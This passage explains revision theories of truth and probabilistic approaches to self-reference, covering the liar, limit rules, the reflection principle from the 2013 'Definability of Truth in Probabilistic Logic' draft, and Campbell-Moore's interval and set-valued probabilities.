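If the agent starts by counting exactly one of the first two sentences as true, their values never change, so the third is true. If it starts by counting both or neither as true, both values change at every stage, and the third is false. The fourth is false from stage 2 onwards whatever the starting point, because the number of true sentences among the first three is then always zero or two. We would naturally infer that the fourth is false from the premise that the third is true, but the revision process gives the agent only the conclusion, because the third is false from some starting points.

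### Why the liar leads to no contradiction

The agent accepts the definition "λ is true =df λ is not true". Here "=df" is a definitional "if and only if" that connects two stages, so λ is in the extension of "true" at the next stage if and only if λ is not true on the present hypothesis. If the definition were a material biconditional, which is true when both sides have the same truth value, the agent would be accepting a contradiction.

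Definitions and material biconditionals also differ in grammar. A material biconditional is a sentence and can be part of a longer one, as in "(P if and only if Q) if and only if R", but a definition can't be nested this way. We can also add a definition to a language whose only connectives are "and" and "or", even though no formula in that language can express a material biconditional.

For finite definitions, Gupta describes a calculus, C₀, in which each line of a proof has a whole number as its index, marking the stage of revision. From A(t, G) with index i, the agent may infer Gt with index i + 1, and vice versa. The logical rules are classical but don't shift indices, so the agent may join two lines with "and" only if they have the same index. A sentence without the defined predicate may take any index, since the facts in the ground model are the same at every stage. C₀ proves exactly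 the sentences that are valid for finite definitions, although no such calculus is possible for circular definitions in general.

The indices show where the liar argument fails. Suppose that λ is true, with index 1. By the definition, λ is not true, with index 0. These two lines contradict each other only if we ignore the indices, and the agent can't combine them using the rule for "and" because their indices differ. The agent can draw conclusions about λ indefinitely, but each depends on a hypothesis about the previous stage, and λ is not both true and not true on any single hypothesis.

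Because each stage is classical, "λ is true or λ is not true" holds at every stage, although neither half has a stable truth value. Orilia and Varzi, in *Truth and Circular Definitions*, compare this to supervaluation and question whether it is as neutral as it looks. They report Steve Yablo's observation that the method assumes one of the hypotheses is correct. Someone who thinks the liar is neither true nor untrue has no reason to accept that assumption.

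Gupta and Belnap also discuss what Haim Gaifman called the black hole problem. Suppose I write "λ is not true" on a separate page, as a comment on the liar. My comment uses the same words as the liar but isn't about itself. It still doesn't settle, because it has the same value as λ on every hypothesis. Gupta and Belnap accept this result, arguing that anyone who calls the liar untrue invites the response that it must then be true, and that this circle of reflection has no natural stopping point. An agent that follows their theory therefore can't report the liar's failure by calling it untrue, just as Kripke's agent couldn't.

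### What to do at a limit stage

Truth needs infinitely many stages, as the earlier series of truth claims showed, and so do some simpler definitions. Gupta gives the example of a relation R with the definition

Rxy =df for some z, Rxz and Rzy.

Suppose the agent starts with the hypothesis that R relates each natural number n to n + 1. R then relates n to n + 2 at stage 1, to n + 4 at stage 2, and to n + 8 at stage 3. No finite stage repeats an earlier one, but each pair of numbers appears in R at most once and is excluded at every later stage. At stage ω the agent can therefore exclude every pair, after which R stays empty.

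This follows the one principle that all versions of the theory share: a verdict that has stopped changing before a limit stage carries over to that stage. Kripke's agent needed nothing more, because it never withdrew a verdict. But revision sequences typically aren't monotonic, as Gupta (2008) points out in *Notes to Definitions*, so the agent also needs a rule for sentences whose verdicts are still changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three such rules, which the table applies to the liar at stage ω.

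| Limit rule for unstable sentences | λ started out | λ started in |
|---|---|---|
| Herzberger 1982: count them as not true | out | out |
| Gupta 1982: return to the initial value | out | in |
| Gupta and Belnap 1993: choose either value | either | either |

The liar starts alternating again at ω+1 under each rule, so none of them gives it a stable value, but the choice of rule matters for other sentences. Herzberger's and Gupta's rules allow only one sequence from a given initial hypothesis. The free rule of 1993 allows many, and the agent may assert a sentence outright only if it settles the same way in all of them, which makes the agent more cautious. Herzberger's rule, by contrast, excludes two unrelated liars from the extension of the truth predicate at every limit stage, so they appear to agree from then on. Aladdin Yaqūb argues that even the free rule allows too many such artefacts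 in individual sequences, and he adds constraints relating the verdicts at different limit stages.

None of these three rules settles every sentence that we can settle by ordinary reasoning. Löwe's example is a pair of sentences:

- At least one of these two sentences is false.
- Both of these two sentences are false.

If the second were true, it would be false, so it is false. The first is then true. These are the only consistent values, and an agent that starts with exactly one sentence in reaches them after at most one revision. But if it starts with both out, both are in at stage 1, out at stage 2, and so on. Under Herzberger's or Gupta's rule, both are out again at ω and the alternation never ends. The free rule allows the agent to put exactly one of them in at ω, after which the verdicts settle, but doesn't require it. So in some revision sequences neither sentence settles. Roy Cook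 took a case of this kind as a failure of the theory.

Gupta and Belnap had already discussed a similar example, and they suggested looking only at fully varied sequences, in which the agent eventually tries every hypothesis compatible with the verdicts that have settled. For Löwe's pair, it must therefore try a hypothesis on which exactly one sentence is true, and it can't leave the correct values once it reaches them. Löwe confirms that on these sequences the first sentence is true and the second false. But Orilia and Varzi note that Gupta and Belnap's book doesn't construct a system that uses only fully varied sequences.

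### Stable and nearly stable truth

A revision sequence assigns a hypothesis h_ζ to every ordinal ζ. At successor stages, h_{ζ+1} = ρ(h_ζ). At limit stages, we use the free limit rule, under which every verdict that has stabilised carries over.

- A sentence is **stably true** in a revision sequence if there is a stage after which it is always in.
- A sentence is **nearly stably true** in a revision sequence if there is a stage θ such that, for every ζ ≥ θ, there is a natural number n for which the sentence is in at stage ζ + m whenever m ≥ n.
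- A sentence is **categorically true** in a ground model if it is stably true in every revision sequence, whatever the starting hypothesis.

The definitions for "false" are parallel. The verdict on a nearly stable sentence may keep changing after θ, but only for finitely many stages after each limit stage. The encyclopedia's example is an infinite list of sentences: D₀ is "Some sentence in this list is not true", D₁ is "D₀ is true", D₂ is "D₁ is true", and so on. The agent starts by counting none of them as true.

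| Sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ω | ω+1 | ω+2 | ω+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₀ | out | in | in | in | in | out | in | in |
| D₁ | out | out | in | in | in | in | out | in |
| D₂ | out | out | out | in | in | in | in | out |

Each sentence enters the extension of the truth predicate at some finite stage and stays there until ω, so at ω the extension contains the whole list. D₀ is then false, so it drops out at ω+1. Its absence makes it true again, so it returns at ω+2, but by then D₁ has dropped out. The gap moves down the list one sentence at a time. At ω×2 every sentence is in again, and the same thing happens after every later limit stage. None of the sentences is stably true, but all of them are nearly stably true.

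Gupta and Belnap define three theories of truth from these notions:

- T* accepts the sentences that are stably true in every revision sequence.
- T# accepts the sentences that are nearly stably true in every revision sequence.
- Tᶜ applies the stability test using only hypotheses that are complete and consistent, meaning that each of them is a consistent set containing every sentence or its negation.

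Every stably true sentence is nearly stably true, so T# accepts everything that T* accepts. It also accepts some basic laws that T* doesn't, such as "The negation of λ is true if and only if λ is not true", where "if and only if" is the ordinary material connective. The hypothesis at a successor stage is the set of all sentences true in a single classical model, so it contains exactly one of λ and its negation. The agent therefore finds this sentence true after any successor stage.

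A limit stage gives no such guarantee. Both λ and ¬λ are unstable up to ω, so the free rule lets the agent put both in the truth predicate's extension at stage ω.

| Sentence | 2 | 3 | ω | ω+1 | ω+2 | ω+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | out | in | in | out | in | out |
| ¬λ | in | out | in | in | out | in |
| ¬λ is true if and only if λ is not true | in | in | in | out | in | in |

The law is still in at ω, because it was stable up to that point. But when the agent evaluates it using the hypothesis at ω, it finds both λ and ¬λ true, so the law is false and drops out at ω+1. The hypothesis at ω+1 again contains exactly one of λ and ¬λ, so the law returns at ω+2. If the agent makes the same choice at every limit stage, the law drops out after each one, so it isn't stably true and T* doesn't validate it. T# does validate it, because the law is out for only one stage after each limit. T*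 still wouldn't validate the law under Herzberger's rule, because that rule puts both λ and ¬λ out at ω, which also makes the law false.

T# also validates the laws that a conjunction is true if and only if both conjuncts are, and that a disjunction is true if and only if at least one disjunct is, but T* validates neither. Tᶜ keeps the negation law by excluding any hypothesis that contains both λ and ¬λ, or neither. In a related solution that Campbell-Moore proposed in 2019, both verdicts on single sentences and properties of the whole hypothesis carry over to limit stages. On a suitable version of this rule, the hypothesis at every limit stage is complete and consistent.

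In the example of the list, "D₀ is true", "D₁ is true" and so on for every number all hold under T#, but so does "Some sentence in this list is not true", which makes T# ω-inconsistent. Gupta and Belnap also claimed that truth always behaves like a classical concept in languages without vicious reference. This is so for T*, but Philip Kremer argued in 2010 that it isn't so for T#. According to Orilia and Varzi, T# is the best of the three at capturing our ordinary inferences about truth, though Gupta and Belnap don't commit to any of them. T# is the natural choice for an agent that needs to reason freely with the laws of negation, conjunction and disjunction, and T* for one that can't tolerate even brief reversals.

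### The revision rule as the meaning of "true"

Gupta and Belnap use "signification" for whatever carries all the information about how a word applies to things in a given world. The signification of "short" can be the set of short things. If "true" has no fixed extension, it needs a different kind of signification, and they propose the revision rule ρ. Their signification thesis is that the T-biconditionals fix the signification of "true" in every world, where a ground model represents each world.

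The T-biconditionals determine exactly one revision rule, even when no classical extension satisfies them or more than one does. What "true" signifies therefore depends only on the other facts and the meanings of the other words. The rule doesn't give the truth-teller, τ, a truth value, since revision preserves whichever value the agent first supposes. The agent concludes that it has no categorical verdict on τ, not that τ is neither true nor false.

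Yaqūb (1993) agrees that truth is a circular concept and that the T-biconditionals are definitional, but he disagrees about what follows. In his view, truth conditions that involve truth itself can hold or fail only in a world where "true" already has an extension, so we must posit an initial extension before revision can begin. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the signification of "true" is then a particular revision sequence. The non-semantic facts don't determine which one, and Yaqūb accepts that truth in a two-valued language doesn't depend on those facts alone. Under the free limit rule, even an initial hypothesis doesn't determine the sequence, because we still have to make decisions at the limit stages (Kremer and Rivello 2023, *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*).

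Gupta and Belnap's view has the advantage of giving no starting hypothesis special treatment. It also partly answers Löwe's worry about the number of competing systems. He asks whether the answers should depend on small differences in how we set up the sequences if revision is fundamental to understanding truth. T*, T# and Tᶜ all use the same revision rule, so on the signification thesis "true" means the same in all three, and they differ only in what to assert.

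Löwe proposes treating the patterns in the revision sequences as the analysis of truth, rather than trying to extract a list of true sentences from them. The liar is problematic because no hypothesis about it is stable, and the truth-teller is problematic because two conflicting hypotheses about it are stable. We lose this difference if we label both sentences "undefined". The proposal describes well how truth behaves, but an agent that has to assert some sentences and deny others still needs a test such as T* or T# to turn the patterns into verdicts.

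## Can an agent hold consistent probabilities about its own probabilities?

Kripke's agent never gives the liar a truth value, and an agent that follows the revision rule keeps changing its verdict. An agent that works with probabilities can instead believe the liar to an intermediate degree. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wanted a logic for AI systems that reason about themselves. In their 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, they showed that such an agent can describe its own probabilities consistently, as long as it doesn't have to know them exactly.

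The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, reproduces part of the draft's introduction. The draft objects that Kripke's language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. These can include harmless generalisations about truth, such as "Every sentence is true or not true", which is undefined under the strong Kleene rules. It argues that an agent loses little by giving some sentences a probability between 0 and 1, because most meaningful assertions need probabilities anyway.

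### Coherent probabilities

Write p(φ) for the agent's probability for the sentence φ, a number from 0 to 1. An agent is certain of a sentence if it gives it probability 1. The assignment p is a coherent probability if it meets three conditions:

- p(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a logical truth;
- p(φ) = p(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent;
- p(φ) = p(φ and ψ) + p(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ.

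By the third condition, the probability of rain is the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind. Contradictions get probability 0 without a separate rule, because if φ is a contradiction, then "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" are both equivalent to φ, so p(φ) = 2p(φ). The 2013 draft listed the rule that contradictions have probability 0 instead of the rule that equivalent sentences have the same probability. Readers of an online exposition, *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, found that they couldn't derive even that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ", and one proposed adding the rule about equivalent sentences.

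We can also think of a coherent probability as a distribution of weight over complete descriptions of the world. Suppose an agent considers only rain and wind. It gives weight 0.3 to rain with wind, 0.3 to rain without wind, 0.1 to wind without rain, and 0.3 to neither. Its probability is then 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for "rain or wind". In a full language, the complete descriptions are complete consistent theories, like the hypotheses that Gupta and Belnap use for Tᶜ. The probability of φ is the total weight of the theories that contain φ.

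Every coherent p comes from such a distribution. The draft's proof, as the *Walkthrough* explains it, builds a theory at random:

1. List all the sentences of the language, and start with an empty theory.
2. Find the next sentence that the theory so far neither proves nor refutes. Add it with the probability that p gives it conditional on the theory so far, and otherwise add its negation.
3. Repeat this without end. The finished theory is consistent and settles every sentence.

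As the random theory grows, the conditional probability of φ may rise or fall, but its expected value remains p(φ). The conditional probability ends at 1 if the finished theory contains φ and at 0 if it doesn't, so the finished theory contains φ with probability p(φ), the probability the agent gave it.

Coherence requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. From here on, we also assume that the agent is certain of a background theory that includes arithmetic. An agent that puts all its weight on a single theory assigns every sentence a probability of 0 or 1.

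### Exact introspection leads to contradiction

To talk about its own probabilities, the agent needs a term in its language, P⌜φ⌝, that is meant to denote p(φ), the probability it assigns to the sentence φ. Coherence doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs about P⌜φ⌝ are correct. A coherent agent could have p(φ) = 1 and still give probability 0 to "P⌜φ⌝ = 1".

Exact introspection would prevent such mistakes: if p(φ) = x, then p(P⌜φ⌝ = x) = 1. But no coherent probability satisfies this for every sentence, as Campbell-Moore shows with the threshold sentence π with index 1/2. Arithmetic proves

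π ↔ P⌜π⌝ < 1/2,

so the agent must give both sides the same probability.

- Suppose p(π) is below 1/2, say 0.2. By introspection, the agent is certain that P⌜π⌝ = 0.2. It is therefore certain that P⌜π⌝ is below 1/2, which is what π says, so p(π) = 1.
- Suppose p(π) is at least 1/2, say 0.8. The agent is then certain that P⌜π⌝ = 0.8, so it is certain that π is false, and p(π) = 0.

Either way, p(π) differs from the value we supposed. The argument requires only that the agent is certain which side of the threshold p(π) is on, and doesn't depend on the exact value.

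Limiting introspection to certainties doesn't fully solve the problem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that if an agent is certain of a sentence, it is also certain that it is certain of that sentence. Let γ be the sentence "I am not certain of γ".

1. Suppose the agent is certain of γ. By the principle, it is certain that it is certain of γ.
2. The agent is also certain that if it is certain of γ, then γ is false, because this follows from what γ says.
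3. So the agent is certain that γ is false. But it can't be certain of both γ and its negation, so it isn't certain of γ after all.
4. The rest goes as in Montague's argument about knowability: we have proved γ, so the agent is certain of it, which contradicts step 3.

Step 4 assumes that the agent is certain of everything we can prove. Our proof of γ depends on the introspection principle, so the agent has to be certain of that principle too. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* notes that the proof therefore doesn't exclude models in which the principle holds but the agent isn't certain of it.

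Michael Caie used the conflict between coherence and exact introspection to argue that rationality does not require coherence. Campbell-Moore prefers to restate introspection using a truth predicate. Christiano and his co-authors keep coherence but require slightly less self-knowledge.

### The reflection principle

Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and to all rational numbers a and b:

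if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

Suppose the agent's probability for rain is 0.7. It is then certain that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and also between 0.699999 and 0.700001. It doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7, because every open interval around 0.7 contains other numbers.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano brought the basic idea to a workshop, where the group spent a week proving that one version after another either couldn't work or wouldn't serve their purpose. A tempting version to try is the two-way principle:

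a < p(φ) < b if and only if p(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

The threshold sentence with index 1 refutes it. Here π is equivalent to P⌜π⌝ < 1. Taking b = 1 and any a below 0, the two-way principle gives

p(π) < 1 ⇔ p(P⌜π⌝ < 1) = 1 ⇔ p(π) = 1.

This is a contradiction, because every probability is either below 1 or equal to 1, and none is both. The one-way principle rules out p(π) < 1 but allows p(π) = 1. To rule out p(π) = 1 as well, we would need the converse, by which an agent certain that its probability is below 1 must have a probability below 1.

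The one-way principle still gives us most of the converse. Its contrapositive is

if p(a ≤ P⌜φ⌝ ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ p(φ) ≤ b.

If an agent is certain that a < P⌜φ⌝ < b, then p(φ) does lie between a and b, though it may equal one of the endpoints. Suppose instead that p(φ) were below a. By reflection, the agent would be certain that P⌜φ⌝ is below a, so it would assign probability 0 to the claim that P⌜φ⌝ is between a and b. The same reasoning applies if p(φ) is above b.

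Coherence prevents an agent from trivially satisfying the one-way principle by being certain of every interval statement, which a reader of the announcement had worried was possible. A coherent agent can't be certain both that its probability for rain is between 0.1 and 0.2 and that it is between 0.6 and 0.8. The principle seems too strong to describe ordinary introspection, because people are often unsure how confident they are. An agent that satisfies it can't be unsure by any amount it could measure. If its probability for rain is 0.7, for example, it must assign zero probability to that value being 0.6 or less.

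### The value of a threshold sentence

Let π be the threshold sentence with rational index r, where 0 < r ≤ 1. The reflection principle determines the agent's probability for π.

- If p(π) < r, the agent is certain that P⌜π⌝ < r. This is what π says, so p(π) = 1, and p(π) isn't below r after all.
- If p(π) > r, the agent is certain that P⌜π⌝ > r. It is therefore certain that π is false, so p(π) = 0, and p(π) isn't above r after all.

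The only remaining possibility is p(π) = r. Exact introspection rules out this value too, because an agent certain that P⌜π⌝ = r would be certain that π is false. But the reflection principle makes the agent certain only that P⌜π⌝ lies in intervals that extend to both sides of r. The agent can therefore remain uncertain whether P⌜π⌝ is below r, and so whether π is true.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." With r = 0.3, an agent that satisfies the principle has these beliefs about its own probability for the sentence:

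| Claim about the agent's probability for π | Agent's probability for the claim |
|---|---|
| It is above 0.2999 | 1 |
| It is below 0.30001 | 1 |
| It is below 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It is 0.3 or more | 0.7 |

The first two rows come from the reflection principle. The third claim is equivalent to π, so it has the same probability, and the fourth is the negation of the third. Yudkowsky describes such an agent as thinking there is about a 30% chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over, but the derivation doesn't determine how the 70% divides between "exactly 0.3" and "slightly over".

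The gap below 0.3 must be smaller than every positive fraction, because the agent is certain that its probability differs from 0.3 by less than any given positive fraction. No positive standard number is that small, so some of the theories the agent gives weight to have only non-standard models.

Threshold sentences also explain why the agent needs probabilities between 0 and 1. An early version of the draft mistakenly stated the main theorem only for sentences without P. A reader pointed out that this made the theorem trivial, since an agent could satisfy it using only probabilities of 0 and 1. The proof already covered sentences with P, including the threshold sentence with index 1/2, which must get probability 1/2.

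According to the *Walkthrough*, the draft concludes that Tarski's theorem is in some sense an artefact of demanding infinite precision. That is a fair diagnosis, but the agent still has no exact truth predicate. It can't use "has probability 1 for me" as one, because it gives probability 1 to the threshold sentence with index 1, which makes that sentence false.

### Why a reflective probability exists

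So far we have worked out what a probability that satisfies the reflection principle would be like, but we haven't shown that one exists. The agent has to satisfy the principle for every sentence at once, including sentences that compare its probabilities for other self-referential sentences. The draft uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible. The theorem applies to maps that can send a point to a set of points instead of a single one.

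1. **The space.** Treat each p as a point with one coordinate for each sentence. Let A be the set of coherent probabilities that are certain of the background theory. A is not empty, because the background theory has a model, and we can give probability 1 to whatever is true in that model and 0 to everything else. A is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. It is also compact, which here means that every sequence in A has a subsequence that converges to a member of A. This holds because each coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and the conditions on p are equations that remain true in the limit.
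2. **The map.** For each p in A, let Rₚ be the set of all the interval statements that are true of p. It contains the sentence "a < P⌜φ⌝ < b" whenever p(φ) lies strictly between a and b. Let f(p) be the set of all q in A that are certain of every sentence in Rₚ. These are the probabilities that an agent could have if it took p to describe its own beliefs. At least one such q exists, because we can take a model of the background theory and interpret P so that P⌜φ⌝ denotes p(φ) for each φ. The set f(p) is convex because an average of two probabilities that are certain of Rₚ is also certain of it.
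3. **The closed graph.** Suppose that p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on converge to p, that q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on converge to q, and that each qₙ is in f(pₙ). We need to show that q is in f(p). Take any interval with a < p(φ) < b. Its ends are open, so pₙ(φ) lies inside it from some n onwards. From then on qₙ is certain that a < P⌜φ⌝ < b, and so q is certain of it too.
4. **The fixed point.** Kakutani's theorem states that a map with these properties on a non-empty, convex, compact set has a point p that belongs to f(p). This p is certain of every true interval statement about itself, which is what the reflection principle requires.

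Kakutani's original theorem covers spaces with finitely many dimensions, but A has infinitely many. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* traced the general version to a textbook by Aliprantis and Border.

We can see how the proof works by following a single coordinate, the probability of π with index 0.3.

| If the agent took its probability for π to be | f allows it to give π the probability |
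|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 1 only |
| exactly 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | 0 only |

The middle row depends on a standard fact about first-order logic, that a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. For any finite number of intervals around 0.3, some number slightly below 0.3 lies in all of them, as does 0.3 itself. The full set Rₚ is therefore consistent with both π and its negation, so the agent can divide its weight between them in any proportion. For example, it can give π probability 0.3, the value it started with.

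With exact introspection, the middle row would allow only 0. The map would then jump from 1 to 0 at the threshold, and no value would map to itself. It would also fail the test in step 3. If the agent takes its probability for π to be 0.29, then 0.299, then 0.2999 and so on, it must give π probability 1 each time, but at the limit, 0.3, it would have to give π probability 0.

The map f resembles a revision rule because it takes a supposed state of the agent and returns the beliefs that fit it. The liar alternates under the revision rule because the rule returns a single extension for "true". At the threshold, f instead returns a range of probabilities that includes the one we need.

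The theorem requires that the background theory not contain P. Step 2 relies on this, because we must be able to interpret P however p requires. Suppose the background theory included the axiom "My probability for '0 = 1' is above 1/2". A coherent agent gives "0 = 1" probability 0, so by reflection it would be certain that one of its own axioms is false. This restriction matters for applications. For example, an agent whose background theory is set theory can't automatically extend its general axioms to formulas that contain P.

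### Finding and choosing a fixed point

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges that its proof is non-constructive. Kakutani's theorem establishes that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it. Applying f repeatedly may not find one. If an agent starts by giving π with index 0.3 a probability of 0.2, f sends that probability to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and it never reaches 0.3. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later presented a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including claims about its own probabilities, and refines them over time.

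There may also be many fixed points. We would expect some of this variety, since two agents with different evidence can both know their own probabilities. The same proof works if we fix any coherent probabilities for the sentences without P, provided they assign probability 1 to the background theory, and use only the members of A that agree with them. But agents that agree on all those sentences may still differ about the probabilistic counterpart of the truth-teller. Kripke could single out the least fixed point because every other fixed point extends it. No reflective probability extends another, because each already assigns a number to every sentence, so an agent needs some other reason to adopt a particular one.

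Another reader objected that the draft doesn't show that p is definable in the agent's original language, and suspected that a metalanguage had been reintroduced unnoticed. The objection has some merit, because although the theorem guarantees that the agent's beliefs about P⌜φ⌝ approximate p(φ) as closely as we like, we state that guarantee from outside the agent's language. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents an impossibility result for one attempt to state it within that language.

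## What happens when probability is added to revision and to Kripke's construction?

Christiano and his co-authors gave their agent a single probability for each sentence, which required weakening introspection. Others have started from a theory of truth and added probability to it. Adding probability to Kripke's construction gives the agent a range or a set of probabilities for some sentences, while adding it to revision theory gives the agent a number for how often a sentence comes out true along the revision sequence.

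### Intervals over possible worlds

Kripke's agent evaluates "S is true" by looking up its verdict on S. To evaluate "S has probability at least 1/2", it also needs verdicts on S in other situations it considers possible. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) therefore runs Kripke's construction at many possible worlds together. Each world w has its own ground model and a measure m_w, which gives the weight an agent in w puts on each set of worlds.

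Her example is an urn with thirty yellow, thirty blue and thirty red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue, the agent puts weight 1/2 on each of two worlds, one where it is blue and one where it is red. The first jump settles the colour of the ball at each world. The second makes "'The ball is blue' has probability 1/2" true, and the third makes it true that the agent is certain of this.

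The rule for probability claims allows for sentences that have no truth value yet. The claim that φ has probability at least r is

- true at w if the worlds where φ is already true have a total weight of at least r;
- false at w if the worlds where φ is already false have a total weight of more than 1 − r;
- otherwise undefined.

Suppose the agent gives weight 1/3 to each of three worlds, and φ is true at the first, false at the second and undefined at the third. Then "at least 0.3" is true. "At least 0.7" is false, because φ could reach 2/3 at most. "At least 0.5" is undefined, since it depends on the third world. The agent's probability for φ is therefore the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. In general,

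lower(φ) = m_w{v : φ is true at v},
upper(φ) = 1 − m_w{v : φ is false at v}.

The other rules are the strong Kleene ones, so the jump is still monotone and fixed points exist for the reason Kripke gave. Grounded sentences get a single number. The problem cases get the following values at the least fixed point.

| Sentence | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 or λ | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 0 | 1 |
| π with index 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
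| λ or not λ | 0 | 1 |
| λ and not λ | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows break ordinary laws of probability. A logical truth should have probability 1 and a contradiction 0, but here both have the interval from 0 to 1. The lower probabilities of λ and its negation also add up to 0 instead of 1. Lower probabilities do still satisfy lower(φ) + lower(ψ) = lower(φ and ψ) + lower(φ or ψ), and Campbell-Moore shows that they are probabilities in a generalised sense, with Kleene's logic in place of classical logic. The agent gets less information than it did from the reflection principle, which gave π the exact value 1/2. The interval from 0 to 1 excludes no value, and the truth-teller has the same interval.

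### Introspection with a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore gets her final semantics from the partial evaluation by turning each world into a classical model, placing every undefined claim about truth or probability outside the extension of its predicate. In the resulting model, the claim that π has probability at least 1/2 is false because π's lower probability is 0, and the claim that π has probability below 1/2 is false because its upper probability is 1.

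This causes trouble for the obvious principle of negative introspection:

if φ does not have probability at least r, then the agent is certain that it does not.

For φ = π and r = 1/2, the first half holds. But the second half fails, because the claim that π lacks a probability of at least 1/2 was undefined during the construction, so it too has the interval from 0 to 1. Following a strategy that Johannes Stern had used for necessity, Campbell-Moore inserts a truth predicate:

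T⌜φ does not have probability at least r⌝ → the agent is certain that φ does not have probability at least r.

The case of π is now harmless, because the sentence inside the quotation marks isn't in the extension of "true". The restated principle holds at every fixed point if the agent is certain of its own measure, meaning that m_w gives weight 1 to the worlds v with m_v = m_w. If the claim about φ is true at w, then the worlds where φ is false have enough weight by m_w. The claim is therefore also true at every v with m_v = m_w, and these worlds have weight 1 by m_w.

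Positive introspection ("if φ has probability at least r, the agent is certain that it does") holds at fixed points even without the truth predicate. Campbell-Moore could have kept this principle and dropped the negative one, but she considers that less systematic. She presents the restatement as a reply to Caie, since it reconciles introspection with probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The reply only partly succeeds, because it uses generalised probabilities, while Caie's conflict was between introspection and the classical laws.

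The interval theory has a clearer advantage with infinite generalisations. If the numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, the probability that some number is F should be the limit of the probabilities of "0 is F", "0 or 1 is F", "0, 1 or 2 is F" and so on. Logicians call this the Gaifman condition. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle violates it badly. It gives probability 1 to the threshold sentence with index 1, so it is certain that its probability for that sentence is below 1, and therefore at most 1 − 1/n for some n. But for each n, reflection makes it certain that the probability is above 1 − 1/n, so the limit is 0 when the condition requires it to be 1. Campbell-Moore proves that her lower and upper probabilities both satisfy the condition, provided the measures on worlds are countably additive.

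### Sets of probabilities

In her thesis, Campbell-Moore also develops a supervaluational version, which keeps the classical laws. Given a supposed probability function p, Θ(p) assigns each sentence φ the total weight of the worlds where φ is true when p interprets the agent's word for probability at every world. Θ(p) is the probability function that looks best from the perspective of p. If an agent knows all the non-semantic facts and its own state of mind, no function looks best from its own perspective, for the same reason that exact introspection failed. A supposed value below 1/2 for π leads to 1, and a value of 1/2 or more leads to 0.

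A set of functions can do better. Apply Θ to each member of a set 𝒫 and collect the results:

Θ(𝒫) = {Θ(p) : p is in 𝒫}.

The set is a stable state if Θ(𝒫) = 𝒫. Each member is then what some member recommends, though often not what it recommends itself. The values for three sentences are:

| Sentence | Values in a stable state |
|---|---|
| π with index 1/2 | {0, 1} |
| "I will do the handstand", true if and only if my probability for it is at least 1/2 | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} |
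| "I will make the free throw", as described below | {0.1, 1} |

The free-throw case comes from Caie. The player gives weight 0.1 to a world where she will succeed whatever she believes, and 0.9 to a world where she will succeed if and only if her probability of success is below 1/2. If her supposed probability is below 1/2, she succeeds in both worlds, so her revised probability is 1. If it is 1/2 or higher, she succeeds only in the first world, so her revised probability is 0.1. The strong Kleene rules would give her the whole interval from 0.1 to 1.

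Theories of imprecise credence often require a convex set, one that includes everything between any two members. Campbell-Moore leaves out the values between 0 and 1 for π, because no supposed value makes 0.5 the recommended credence. She also denies that one member is correct and we merely can't tell which, since an agent who adopted any member would judge it to be bad. Jack Spencer raised a difficulty that she leaves open. If the agent's state of mind is the whole set, an introspective agent should be able to recognise that, and a language that can describe such sets would bring back the conflict with introspection.

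There is also a mathematical difficulty with Campbell-Moore's inference that stable states exist because Θ is monotone, meaning that larger sets lead to larger sets. The empty set is trivially stable, and it is the only stable set for the agent with a single world once the language includes ordinary arithmetic. Consider a probabilistic version of the list from revision theory, in which D₀ is "Some sentence in this list does not have probability 1", D₁ is "D₀ has probability 1", D₂ is "D₁ has probability 1", and so on. Suppose a stable set had a member p₀. Some member p₁ recommends p₀, some p₂ recommends p₁, and so on without end. By the definitions, D₀ is true under any pₙ if and only if it is false under some pₘ with m > n.

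- If D₀ were false at some pₙ, it would be true at every function further back. But for it to be true at the next one back, it must be false somewhere beyond that, which is a contradiction.
- If D₀ were false nowhere, it would be true at p₀, which requires it to be false further back.

So the sets in the table are stable only when we consider a limited stock of sentences. The supervaluations Kripke considered don't have this problem, because they never require one admissible completion to recommend another.

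An agent's probabilities can also become imprecise when they are about another agent's imprecise probabilities. Suppose Ann's probabilities for heads are {0.1, 0.9}, and Owen knows this. The claim that Ann's probability for heads is not at least 1/2 is true for 0.1 and false for 0.9, so Campbell-Moore assigns Owen the probabilities {0, 1} for that claim.

### Counting how often a sentence is true

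Revision theory treats all unstable sentences alike, whether they are true at every second stage or at ninety-nine in a hundred. Hannes Leitgeb proposed in 2008 to measure the difference, and in 2012 he extended the idea to sentences about probability. At each finite stage, the probability of a sentence is the proportion of earlier stages at which it was true:

p_{n+1}(φ) = (number of stages from 0 to n at which φ is true) / (n + 1).

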